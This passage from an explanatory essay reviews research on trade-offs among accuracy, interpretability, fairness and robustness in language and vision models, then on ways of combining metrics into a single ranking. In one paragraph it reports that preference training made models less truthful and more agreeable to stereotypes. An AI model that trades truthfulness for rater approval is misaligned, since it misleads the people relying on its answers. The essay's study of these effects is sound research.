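A forum writer suspected in *Steerling-8B* that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The scores are exact sums, so the concepts must have some effect, but that effect may not match their names. Madsen and colleagues tested this by injecting a concept and rating its presence in the text from 0 to 2. The rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07, though injecting some rarer concepts never raised it. After extra training for this purpose, the rating reached 1.25.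 So the names are often right, but the concept layer alone didn't make the model properly controllable.

The best evidence on how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable comes from *Prototype Language Models* (2026), in which Ley, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same 10 billion tokens. In each pair, one model was ordinary and the other predicted each word from a residual and a small set of prototypes, which are learned patterns tied to groups of similar training passages. A reader can look up the passages behind a prediction.

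| Parameters and training data | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, prototypes | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350 million, FineWeb | 17.8 | 20.2 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| 760 million, FineWeb | 16.2 | 18.4 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb | 15.2 | 16.0 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 15.5 | 17.9 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

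In all five pairs, the prototype model predicted text less well than the ordinary one. It also scored lower on benchmarks in four pairs and tied in the fifth. The tie came from a later run with improved settings, so some of the other gaps may be avoidable. On the Nemotron data, the prototype model needed 50 billion tokens to match what the ordinary one achieved with 10 billion.

Tuning the prototypes may also recover some of the lost accuracy. Ley and colleagues froze the largest FineWeb model and learned which prototypes to strengthen or suppress for each of four multiple-choice tasks. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 points when they used features extracted from the same model after training. The ordinary model had no such tuning, so comparing it with the tuned model isn't fair, but developers can evidently use interpretable parts to correct a model's mistakes.

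Ley and colleagues also apply the Rashomon argument to language. Many models predict text about equally well but organize what they have learned differently. In tests on children's stories, Ley and colleagues could make prototypes much more specific with little change in prediction error. This is better support than the argument from tabular data, but it covers only the last step of the model. In both Steerling and the prototype models, a conventional network does most of the computation before any concept or prototype is used.

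### Whether researchers can measure the trade-off

To say how much accuracy a model loses by being more interpretable, researchers need to measure both. They broadly agree on how to score accuracy, but not interpretability. Researchers in the experiments above variously counted connections, tested descriptions of single units, and added up the contributions of concepts. Nobody knows how to convert one of these measures into another, so nobody can say whether a circuit 16 times smaller is a bigger gain than a concept layer that accounts for 88% of a score. Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is only a proxy, and they checked that people could understand three of their circuits, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each.

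Moshkovitz and colleagues find the same weakness across the field. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Faithfulness tests appeared in 56% and user studies in 11%. The researchers checked only 25 cases, and the model's answers matched their own in 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

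They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. About three quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately, but 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Nearly a quarter had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. People who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey.

Some trade-offs are still meaningful despite these gaps. Within one design, researchers can hold the measure of interpretability fixed and see how much accuracy they lose with each step towards readability, as Gao and colleagues did. Such results don't establish that interpretable models are less accurate in general, because a different measure could change which model counts as interpretable.

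Moshkovitz and colleagues would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps particular people do a particular job. In the invented example, Z makes 38 more mistakes than X per 1,000 posts. If moderators who can read Z's weights correct 38 more mistakes than moderators working with X, the two filters leave the same number of errors on the site. If they correct more than that, Z is the more accurate choice. Finding out whether they do would require a trial with moderators, because faithfulness scores and counts of connections don't measure how many mistakes people catch.

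## Do fairness, robustness and interpretability help or hinder one another?

A team that gives up some accuracy for fairness, robustness or interpretability may change the other two without meaning to. If training a model to be robust also makes it fairer, the team gets two benefits for the same loss of accuracy. If it makes the model less fair, the team loses fairness as well as accuracy, and won't see the loss of fairness by measuring accuracy alone.

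### Swapped names as a test of both fairness and robustness

Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text. In *Accuracy is not all you need*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Lassen and colleagues tested Danish systems for this task by replacing every person's name in a set of labeled sentences. They drew the new names from typical Danish names, from Muslim names used in Denmark, and from male and female Danish names separately.

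*Robustness and Biases*, a documentation page for DaCy, a Danish language toolkit included in these tests, gives an example. The original sentence says that the footballer Peter Schmeichel thinks Denmark can beat England, and the altered version replaces his name with Anne Østergaard's. Both are people, so the correct label stays the same, as it does when researchers add a few typing errors.

Suppose the names in a set of sentences are swapped for names from a particular group. A system that then misses more names is not robust to the swap, and if it misses more Muslim names than Danish ones, it is also unfair. Let s be the system's score on the original sentences and s_g its score with names from group g. Robustness depends on the change from s to s_g, and fairness depends on how much s_g differs between groups. If no swap moves the score by more than 1 point in either direction, the scores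 for any two groups can differ by at most 2 points. However, equal scores across groups don't guarantee robustness, because a system could lose 10 points whichever group's names it received.

The Danish systems handled changes of gender well, but according to Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues, all of them did significantly worse on Muslim names. DaCy's documentation lists the toolkit's largest model as an exception, possibly because it was trained on many languages. Aarhus University's *New study* describes a follow-up that compared men and women with majority and minority names. Two of ten models, DaCy's largest and ScandiNER, met its fairness criteria.

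These swaps only test how a system treats the people a text mentions. Changing a name doesn't turn a standard English post into a dialect post, so a filter could pass every such test and still work badly for the dialect's speakers.

### Training against word substitutions

If tests of fairness and robustness overlap, training for robustness might also improve fairness. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested this on two tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting people's occupations from their biographies.

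They began with a list of substitutes for each word, mostly synonyms. For a small neural network, they calculated an upper limit on the loss that any combination of substitutes could cause, and trained the network on

(1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × upper limit on the loss after substitution

where λ sets how much robustness counts. For BERT, they used a different method that makes random substitutions. Both methods allow researchers to certify an answer, meaning to guarantee that no permitted substitution will change it.

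For toxicity, the task score is the probability that the model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. The fairness gap adds up how far each identity group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates. For occupations, the task score is accuracy, and the fairness gap uses only the true positive rates of men and women.

| Task and model | Task score | Fairness gap | Certified accuracy |
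|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, small network | 0.957 → 0.913 | 0.508 → 0.184 | 27.0% → 93.4% |
| Toxicity, BERT | 0.914 → 0.918 | 0.553 → 0.286 | 95.0% → 96.7% |
| Occupations, small network | 0.787 → 0.743 | 0.131 → 0.127 | 11.5% → 70.2% |
| Occupations, BERT | 0.796 → 0.744 | 0.148 → 0.134 | 16.4% → 72.6% |

The fairness gap shrank in all four cases, but the sizes of the reductions are odd if robustness was the cause. On toxicity, BERT's certified accuracy rose by less than two points while its fairness gap nearly halved. On occupations, certified accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but the fairness gap hardly changed.

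The fairness measure also has a weakness, which Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge. A model that never catches a toxic comment has a true positive rate of zero for every group, so there is no gap between groups in that rate. In the small network, the part of the gap due to false positives fell from 0.197 to 0.005, perhaps because the network learned to ignore identity words, or because it flagged far fewer comments of any kind.

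The list of substitutes originally contained no swaps between words for men and women. Adding some reduced the gap on occupations to 0.104 for the small network and 0.097 for BERT. On toxicity, adding them left a larger gap than robust training alone, probably because that test also covered sexual orientation and non-binary people, which the added words did not.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues also compared robust training with three methods designed to reduce bias. On toxicity, robust training did far better, since none of the three brought the small network's gap below 0.49. They report the same advantage on occupations, but in their own figures all three bias methods produced a smaller gap there (0.106 to 0.118) than robust training alone. Combining robust training with reweighted examples gave the smallest toxicity gap, 0.165, but combining it with either of the other two methods gave a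 gap above 0.45, which undid most of the gain.

### Robust training and unequal classes

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that robust training had the opposite effect on images. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by the small changes that most harm its performance. The training photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class.

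| Class | Error on ordinary images, before | Error on ordinary images, after | Error on altered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Before adversarial training, the model got every altered image wrong. Afterwards it resisted most of the attacks on cars but few of those on cats. On ordinary images, the gap between the two classes' error rates grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, although the model made about six times as many errors on cats as on cars both before and after training.

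Xu and colleagues proved that the wider gap need not be merely a result of lower overall accuracy. Their proof uses two classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. To see how it works, suppose that each item is a single number, that the easy class averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the hard class averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier with a single cut-off makes the fewest errors when the cut-off is −0.34, where it gets 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class wrong.

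If an adversary can move any item by 1 towards the other class, the cut-off has to be chosen as though the averages were −1 and 1. The two classes then overlap more, and the best cut-off moves to 0.24, further into the hard class. On unaltered items, errors fall to 1.3% in the easy class and rise to 18.9% in the hard class. Average error increases by less than two percentage points, but the gap between the two classes' error rates more than doubles.

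*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports similar gaps across many datasets and types of model, and attributes them partly to classes that look alike. Giving more weight to the weak classes reduced the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists other remedies proposed since then, and researchers were still working on the problem in 2026.

The two sets of results differ mainly because "group" means something different in each. Cats and dogs are classes that the model has to tell apart, so any change that makes a cat look more like a dog removes evidence it needs. The groups in a toxicity test are identities that should not affect the answer, so a model that learns to give them less weight loses little useful evidence and treats the groups more alike.

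Robust training should therefore help when a model is unfair because it relies on words that it ought to ignore. It may hurt when one group's text is harder to judge, as text in a rare dialect might be, but neither experiment tested this. Robust training can also fail when the unwanted pattern is real. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, point out that the link between gender and occupation holds in most texts because it holds in the world. A model can rely on it and remain accurate on new data. Someone has to decide that the model shouldn't reproduce the link, because a robustness test can't show this.

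### Fairer models and better explanations

Fairness and interpretability seem complementary, because an explanation might show that a decision rests on someone's gender. Brandl and colleagues tested whether improving one improves the other. They used 10,000 short biographies of people in five medical occupations, comparing men with women, and 4,500 European Court of Human Rights cases, comparing Eastern European states with the rest. In the court cases, the model had to identify which article a state had violated.

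Brandl and colleagues used five methods aimed at fairness. Three of these added copies of examples from rare groups, such as male nurses, replaced names and pronouns with neutral ones, or used group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The other two penalized the model for overconfidence without using group membership. Three further methods used rationale extraction, in which the model bases its prediction on a few selected words or paragraphs. For the models without built-in rationales, the researchers generated explanations after training.

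For each model, the table shows the macro F1 score for the group on which it performed worst, and the share of the human rationale that its explanation recovered.

| Training method | Biographies, worst group | Biographies, rationale recovered | Court cases, worst group | Court cases, rationale recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 52.0% | 83.1 | 48.8% |
| Extra copies of rare examples | 83.8 | 47.8% | 81.8 | 50.5% |
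| Neutral names and pronouns | 82.5 | 48.7% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 84.2 | 48.8% | 80.6 | 49.8% |
| Penalty on large output scores | 85.6 | 49.4% | 84.2 | 49.9% |
| Penalty on predictable successes | 84.5 | 45.5% | 83.6 | 49.2% |
| Basic rationale extraction | 82.2 | 45.7% | 81.3 | 57.1% |
| Rationales, with a rival reading the discarded text | 81.8 | 44.3% | 80.8 | 54.0% |
| Rationales, with a second model weighting all the text | 82.4 | 50.7% | 82.6 | 50.9% |

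Most of the fairness methods did not improve fairness. On the biographies, only the penalty on large output scores helped the worst-served group, by 0.1 points. Rationale extraction made explanations more similar to people's on the court cases but less similar on the biographies.

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent, but their figures are only consistent with that and don't establish it. The correlation between the two measures is about 0.5 across the nine models for biographies and about −0.5 across the eight for court cases. Opposite signs might be expected if the two qualities were unrelated, but with so few models, a moderate relationship that differs between tasks could also go undetected. All three forms of rationale extraction also lowered the worst group's score on both datasets, by between 0.5 and 3.7 points. Much of this was a general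 loss of accuracy, since these models receive less of each text.

Every rationale model scored lower on faithfulness than the ordinary model, even though a predictor that sees only the rationale can't rely on anything else. The test fed the selected words to a separate, larger model and checked whether it could reach the right answer. This measured whether the words were sufficient for the larger model, not whether they explain the original one.

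### Removing gender without removing the gap

Brandl and colleagues tested neutral names and pronouns in a control experiment where every nurse and psychologist in the training biographies was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary model scored zero on male nurses and 14.8 on female surgeons. With neutral names and pronouns, the scores rose to 61.5 and 69.1. The other fairness methods tested still scored zero on male nurses.

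On the real biographies, where the imbalance was milder, the same method made gender harder to detect in the model's internal representations, as intended. A classifier's accuracy at detecting gender from them fell from 93% to 65%. But the difference in performance between men and women grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

Cabello and colleagues argue that removing a biased association helps a group only if its members use words for their own group differently from other people. They call the idea that groups do this the in-group affinity assumption, and found little support for it in the social sciences. A model can also perform poorly for a group without encoding a stereotype about it. For example, people with dyslexia spell the same word in more ways than others do, so a model may make more errors on their texts even if those texts make up a fair share of its training data.

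### Why explanations rarely reveal systematic bias

Explanations might at least help people notice when gender or dialect influences a model. Researchers often say so but seldom use explanations for this purpose. Balkır and colleagues searched for NLP papers that used explanation methods to investigate social bias and found only a handful. Almost all of them concerned hate speech, and most explained just a few examples for illustration.

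One obstacle is that most methods explain a single decision, while unfairness is a pattern across many. Suppose a moderator reads filter X's explanations for 20 random posts from the invented website. On average, four will be in the dialect, and X will have misjudged one of those. From that one post, the moderator can't tell that X gets a quarter of all dialect posts wrong. A moderator who already suspected a problem could look for more dialect posts, but then they wouldn't have discovered the bias from the explanations.

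People can also misread an accurate explanation. Balkır and colleagues give the example of slurs that a community has reclaimed. If a filter removes a post containing such a slur and highlights the word, the decision looks justified to anyone who doesn't know how the community uses it. Developers can manipulate explanations to hide a model's dependence on gender or race, and researchers have shown that this works against several popular explanation methods.

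Two different ideas of fairness are also involved. Fairness scores compare outcomes, such as error rates, but people who look for gendered words in an explanation are judging the procedure, and would prefer a model that doesn't use gender at all. The experiment with neutral pronouns shows that a model can move closer to that ideal while its outcomes become less fair.

Explanations can still be useful for fairness. Balkır and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues, who asked people to mark the words that were the reasons for their labels, and used those words as extra training data for hate speech models. They found that this reduced bias against the communities the posts targeted. The method didn't require anyone to spot the bias by reading the model's explanations.

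### Unequal explanations

Explanations can also be unfair. A rejected loan applicant can do more with three specific reasons than with one vague sentence. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to justify decisions about hiring, medical care, credit and criminal risk. Each pair of prompts stated the same facts and decision but described people from different groups, mostly by changing the name. The study collected 400 pairs of explanations.

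Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, which include length, tone and reading level. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) range from 0.46 to 0.86, conventionally small to large. But d here is the average absolute difference within each pair of texts divided by the standard deviation of those absolute differences, so it is positive whenever the texts differ, whichever group comes off better. Pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution would give a d of 1.32, higher than any of the reported values. The results show that changing a name changes the wording, but not that any group gets worse explanations.

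The signed differences are more informative. Of 25 comparisons between groups, four were statistically significant; chance alone would produce one or two. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Explanations for people with Muslim names contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for people with Christian names, and were written about half a school grade higher in reading level. The religious comparison used only eight scenarios, so it justifies little more than a larger study.

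The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 words for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote under ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another. Veldanda told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

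Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation–Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, tried to fix a similar problem through training. They used HateXplain, whose annotators also marked the words behind their judgments. For posts about each of eight groups, they measured how well a model's highlighted words matched the annotators' on a scale from 0 to 1, then took the difference between the best and worst groups. Their training loss had three parts:

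task loss + 0.2 × rationale loss + 0.5 × adversarial loss

The rationale loss trains the model to predict which words people marked. The adversarial part trains a second classifier to predict the group from the model's internal representations, and trains the model to make that classifier fail.

An ordinary RoBERTa model had only a small disparity to begin with. The difference between groups fell from 0.06 to 0.03, and the effect size from 0.20 to 0.11. When the researchers added each part separately, rationales reduced the difference only from 0.058 to 0.052, though the paper's title credits them, while the adversarial part reduced it to 0.036. Rationales did more to improve the overall match between the model's explanations and people's.

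Accuracy rose as well, so fairness, interpretability and accuracy may all have improved together. The size of the accuracy gain is unclear, because the paper reports 76.3% for the new model but both 69.2% and 74.8% for the ordinary one. The groups are those that the posts target, so the results don't show whether explanations are equally good for posts by different groups of writers.

### Rationales and misleading text

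A model that selects a short rationale from a text and classifies the text using only those words might resist attacks that add text. Suppose someone ends an abusive post with a cheerful sentence about the weather. An ordinary filter uses the whole post, so the extra sentence can lower the post's toxicity score. A rationale model's classification should stay the same as long as its selector still picks the same words.

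In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether rationale models, which select part of the input and predict from that part alone, resist misleading text better than models that read everything. They added such text to the inputs of five tasks, including fact checking and rating reviews. The rationale models showed promise but struggled when the selector was sensitive to where the added text appeared or how it was worded. Training the selector on human rationales did not always help.

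Rationale extraction moves the vulnerability to attack from the predictor to the selector, and it can make an attack more damaging. Suppose the selector in an abuse filter can keep only five words. If it takes all five from a sentence the attacker added, the abusive words never reach the predictor, whereas an ordinary filter would have processed them.

Robust training can also affect explanations. Pruksachatkun and colleagues used LIME to rank the words in comments that the ordinary model had misclassified as toxic and the robust one had classified correctly. Among the five most influential words in each comment, gender words appeared 37 times for the ordinary small network and 23 times for the robust one. For BERT, the count fell from 69 to 37. This is consistent with robust models relying less on identity. But the comparison covered only comments on which robust training had helped, so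 the difference may be smaller on others. An explanation with fewer gender words also isn't necessarily more faithful or easier to understand.

### Training on human preferences

These experiments each concern two goals, but a single change to a language model can affect many qualities. The most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies adopted to turn models that only continue a text into helpful assistants. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Researchers then train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, using the same formula that Fradkin and colleagues used for votes on Arena. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model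 directly on the comparisons.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five qualities of open language models with up to seven billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training used a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Afterward, the models were better at recognizing morally wrong actions, but they were also more likely to agree with stereotypes, less truthful and more likely to reveal private information. Toxicity changed little overall.

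The training rewarded whatever raters noticed and liked when they compared answers. A rater choosing the more helpful of two replies may not check whether it is true. Training a model to give agreeable answers may also lead it to produce answers that agree with stereotypes. Part of the change may come from the test itself, since a model's output can't clearly agree with anything if the model hasn't learned to answer questions.

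These results come from small models that are now several years old, and today's developers use other data and additional training aimed at particular faults. The five qualities also don't include equal performance across groups, resistance to altered inputs or interpretability. But the experiment does show that training for general approval can improve one desirable quality and damage others, so developers need to measure each separately.

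The table sets out the evidence for each pair of goals, with preference training in the last row.

| Goals | Direction of effect | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness across identities and robustness to word substitutions | Mostly helpful | Toxic comments and biographies (Pruksachatkun and colleagues) | Moderate for toxicity, weak for occupations |
| Equal accuracy across classes and robustness to worst-case changes | Harmful | Photographs (Xu and colleagues) | Strong for images, unknown for dialects |
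| Fairness across groups and plausible explanations | No consistent effect | Biographies and court cases (Brandl and colleagues) | Limited, with nine models at most per task |
| Equally plausible explanations across groups and plausibility overall | Helpful when trained together | Hate speech (Talukdar and colleagues) | Weak, from one study with inconsistent figures |
| Rationales and robustness to added text | Mixed | Five text tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Moderate for small models |
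| Several trust-related qualities under preference training | Some better, some worse | Open models up to seven billion parameters (Li and colleagues) | Moderate for those models, uncertain for current ones |

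## Can several goals be combined into one score?

Suppose a website owner has tested three toxicity filters on several qualities and has to install one of them. The owner cares about overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and accuracy on misspelled posts.

| Filter | Overall | Worst group | Misspelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 91.0% | 75% | 74% |
| Y | 90.6% | 89% | 70% |
| Z | 87.2% | 84% | 80% |

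Each filter is the best at something, so all three are on the Pareto front. A model is on the Pareto front if no other available model is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. To choose among the three, the owner has to decide how much each goal matters.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁ × overall + w₂ × worst group + w₃ × misspelled, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

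| Weights | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 87.2 | X |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 82.75 | 85.05 | 84.6 | Y |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 80.0 | 83.2 | 83.7 | Z |

Any of the three can win, although the filters are the same in every row.

Equal weights don't give the metrics equal influence. The filters' overall accuracies differ by at most 3.8 points and their worst-group accuracies by up to 14, so worst-group accuracy affects the ranking far more. The owner could rescale each metric so that the lowest-scoring filter gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1. With equal weights, Y then ranks first with 0.63, ahead of Z with 0.55 and X with 0.47.

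However, rescaling makes the result depend on which filters are compared. Suppose somebody adds a fourth filter that gets only 20% of misspelled posts right and falls within the range of the others on the remaining two metrics. The differences between X, Y and Z on misspelled posts then count for much less, and X overtakes Z.

### Majority votes and cycles

An owner who can't settle on weights might count each metric as one vote. Filter X beats Y on overall accuracy and misspelled posts, Y beats Z on overall accuracy and the worst group, and Z beats X on the worst group and misspelled posts. Whichever filter the owner installs, another beats it by two votes to one.

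The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles among human voters in 1785. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows that they also occur among language models, using published results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers.

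They found a cycle of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects, but only by searching many combinations of models and metrics. In a broader test, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases. It did so in 100% of cases for three versions of accuracy and in 81% for one accuracy metric combined with two efficiency metrics. Cycles are therefore most likely when the metrics measure different goals, which is when people most need help combining them.

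### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns voters, though philosophers have also applied it to the choice between scientific theories. For benchmarks, take any rule that turns the rankings of three or more models on two or more metrics into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

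- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one model is ahead of another on every metric, it is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each metric, whatever other models are in the comparison.
- No single metric settles every comparison regardless of the others.

The proof is shorter and easier if we also require the rule to treat all metrics alike and all models alike. Each pair among X, Y and Z splits the metrics two to one, so the rule must settle all three pairs in the same way. Either the side with two metrics wins each time, which produces the cycle, or the side with one metric does, which produces the same cycle in reverse.

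The rule could also treat every two-to-one split as a tie. Suppose the order is X, Y, Z on two metrics and Y, Z, X on the third. X ties with both Y and Z, so Y and Z should tie as well. But Y is ahead of Z on all three metrics, so it must rank above Z.

People avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. A leaderboard that uses only accuracy gives up the last condition, because accuracy determines the whole ranking. Others give up the complete ranking and leave some pairs unordered, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) does for algorithms that search for the lowest value of a function.

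Another option is to drop the requirement that the rule work for every combination of rankings, since real metrics don't produce them all. Suppose the models can be lined up, perhaps by size, so that each metric has a single peak and falls on both sides of it. With an odd number of metrics and no ties, majority voting then never produces a cycle. X, Y and Z can't be lined up this way, because the one in the middle would never come last, and each of the three filters comes last on some metric.

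The most useful way around this problem is to compare scores across metrics, not just rankings. Rankings show that X beats Y on two metrics and loses on one, but not that it wins by 0.4 and 4 points and loses by 14. If the owner can say what a point on each metric is worth, a weighted sum takes these margins into account and meets every other condition, since adding Z to the comparison doesn't change the scores of X and Y.

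The owner sets the weights according to how much a point on each metric is worth. The metrics here are all percentages of posts classified correctly, which makes them easier to compare than accuracy and speed. But a point on misspelled posts is still worth little to a site that corrects spelling automatically. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that points may be easier to gain on one task than on another, so an average rewards progress on the easier task more.

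### Dynascore and its rates of exchange

Combining accuracy with speed or memory in one score requires an exchange rate, such as how many gigabytes are worth one point of accuracy. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) estimate this rate from the models themselves. Dynaboard was an attempt to build the kind of leaderboard called for in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, which Ethayarajh had co-written. Developers uploaded their models, and the platform ran them all under the same conditions and recorded performance, speed, memory, fairness and robustness.

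For each metric M, Ma and colleagues sort the models by performance and compare each one with the next. The rate of exchange is

r_M = average of |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |perf(xᵢ) − perf(xᵢ₊₁)|

where perf is the main performance score, such as accuracy or F1. If models differ on average by half a gigabyte of memory for each point of accuracy, then each gigabyte saved counts as two points. The combined score is

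Dynascore(x) = Σ w_M × M(x) / r_M

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest equally. Users can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

The three filters show what can go wrong. From X to Y, worst-group accuracy changes by 14 points and overall accuracy by 0.4, a ratio of 35. From Y to Z, the ratio is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The average is about 18.2, so 18 points for the worst-served group convert into one point of overall accuracy. The rate for misspelled posts is about 6.5. With the default weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25,

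Dynascore(X) = 0.5 × 91.0 + 0.25 × 75/18.2 + 0.25 × 74/6.5 ≈ 49.4

Y gets 49.2 and Z gets 47.8. X scores highest, although Y had the highest plain sum with the same weights. X would still score highest if all three weights were equal. The dialect hardly counts after the conversion because X and Y happen to be almost tied on overall accuracy, and dividing by a tiny difference gives a huge rate.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Dynascore's rates are sensitive to small differences in performance, and they offer the default only as a starting point. The rates also reflect what developers have built rather than what anyone would be willing to give up. They can change whenever someone uploads another model, so Dynascore is less stable than a plain weighted sum.

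The published results for sentiment analysis show the benefit of adjustable weights. Under the default weights, T5, a large model, ranked third of seven, and FastText, a small and simple one, ranked last. When Ma and colleagues shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third, ahead of T5. FastText's F1 was only 53, compared with 73 for T5, but it processed more than four times as many texts per second and used less than a fifth of the memory.

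By default, FastText ranked below a program that gives every text the same answer. That program had an F1 of 36 but scored 100 for both fairness and robustness. Ma and colleagues measured these by changing names, pronouns or spellings and checking whether the output changed, which it never does when a program ignores its input. A user who saw only the combined score wouldn't know that this was why the program ranked higher.

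### Minimum thresholds and Pareto fronts

Owners who distrust rates of exchange between goals can set minimum standards and choose the most accurate filter that meets them. If they require at least 80% accuracy for the worst-served group, they choose filter Y. If they also require 75% on misspelled posts, they choose Z. If they keep that requirement and raise the worst-group minimum to 85%, no filter qualifies. With a minimum of 80%, a filter that scores 79.9% fails and one that scores 80% passes, and scoring higher earns no extra credit. Choosing 80% is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight.

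Using thresholds, however, can lead to a compromise that no weighted sum would select. Suppose a fourth filter, V, scores 88.5% overall, 82% for the worst group and 74.5% on misspelled posts. V is on the Pareto front, since none of the other filters matches it on all three metrics. But the average of Y's and Z's scores is 88.9%, 86.5% and 75%, which is higher than V on every metric, so either Y or Z must have a higher weighted sum than V, whatever the weights. If the owner instead requires at least 88%, 80% and 74%, only V qualifies.

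Current benchmarks use thresholds within individual tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the benchmarking firm's general index of language models, a weighted average of nine tests. In one test, models carry out office tasks in simulated business software, and a model that breaks a safeguard scores zero on that task, however much of the work it finished. Another test gives credit for a question about a long document only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model on this second test, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. Because the index averages the tests, a model can make up for breaking a safeguard in one task by doing well elsewhere.

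A Pareto front needs no weights or thresholds. It removes only models that another model matches or beats on every metric, so it can't settle the choice between the rest. The more metrics there are, the fewer models it tends to remove. In Ma and colleagues' results, the program that always gives the same answer is on the front because it is fast, small and perfectly consistent. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis placed a model called Inkling 2 Mini on the front for index score against active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses for each word. Its index score was 20, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra*. No model with as few active parameters scored higher, but a score of 20 may still be too low for a particular job.

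### Mean win rate

Mean win rate compares each model with every other on every metric or task and counts how often it comes out ahead:

mean win rate = comparisons won / (number of metrics × number of rivals)

Mean win rate doesn't require deciding how many points on one goal are worth a point on another, because a win by 0.1 points counts the same as a win by 20. X, Y and Z each win three of their six comparisons, so each has a mean win rate of 50%.

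The company that makes X can break the tie by entering a slightly worse copy of its own filter, even though nobody would install the copy. X beats the copy on all three metrics, which raises its record to six wins out of nine. Z beats the copy on two metrics and finishes with five wins, while Y beats it on one and finishes with four. The makers of Y and Z could do the same for their filters.

Real rankings can change in the same way. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by their average rank across accuracy, speed and answer length, a method closely related to mean win rate. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

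Yet mean win rate is unusually hard to manipulate by training on a benchmark's tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model in first place, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate but only 13 under the ordinary average. The average is probably easier to rig because a near-perfect score on a hard task adds many points, while under mean win rate a model gains nothing further once it has beaten every other model on a task. A publisher more worried about contaminated training data than about duplicate entries might therefore prefer mean win rate to the average.

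### HELM and what followed

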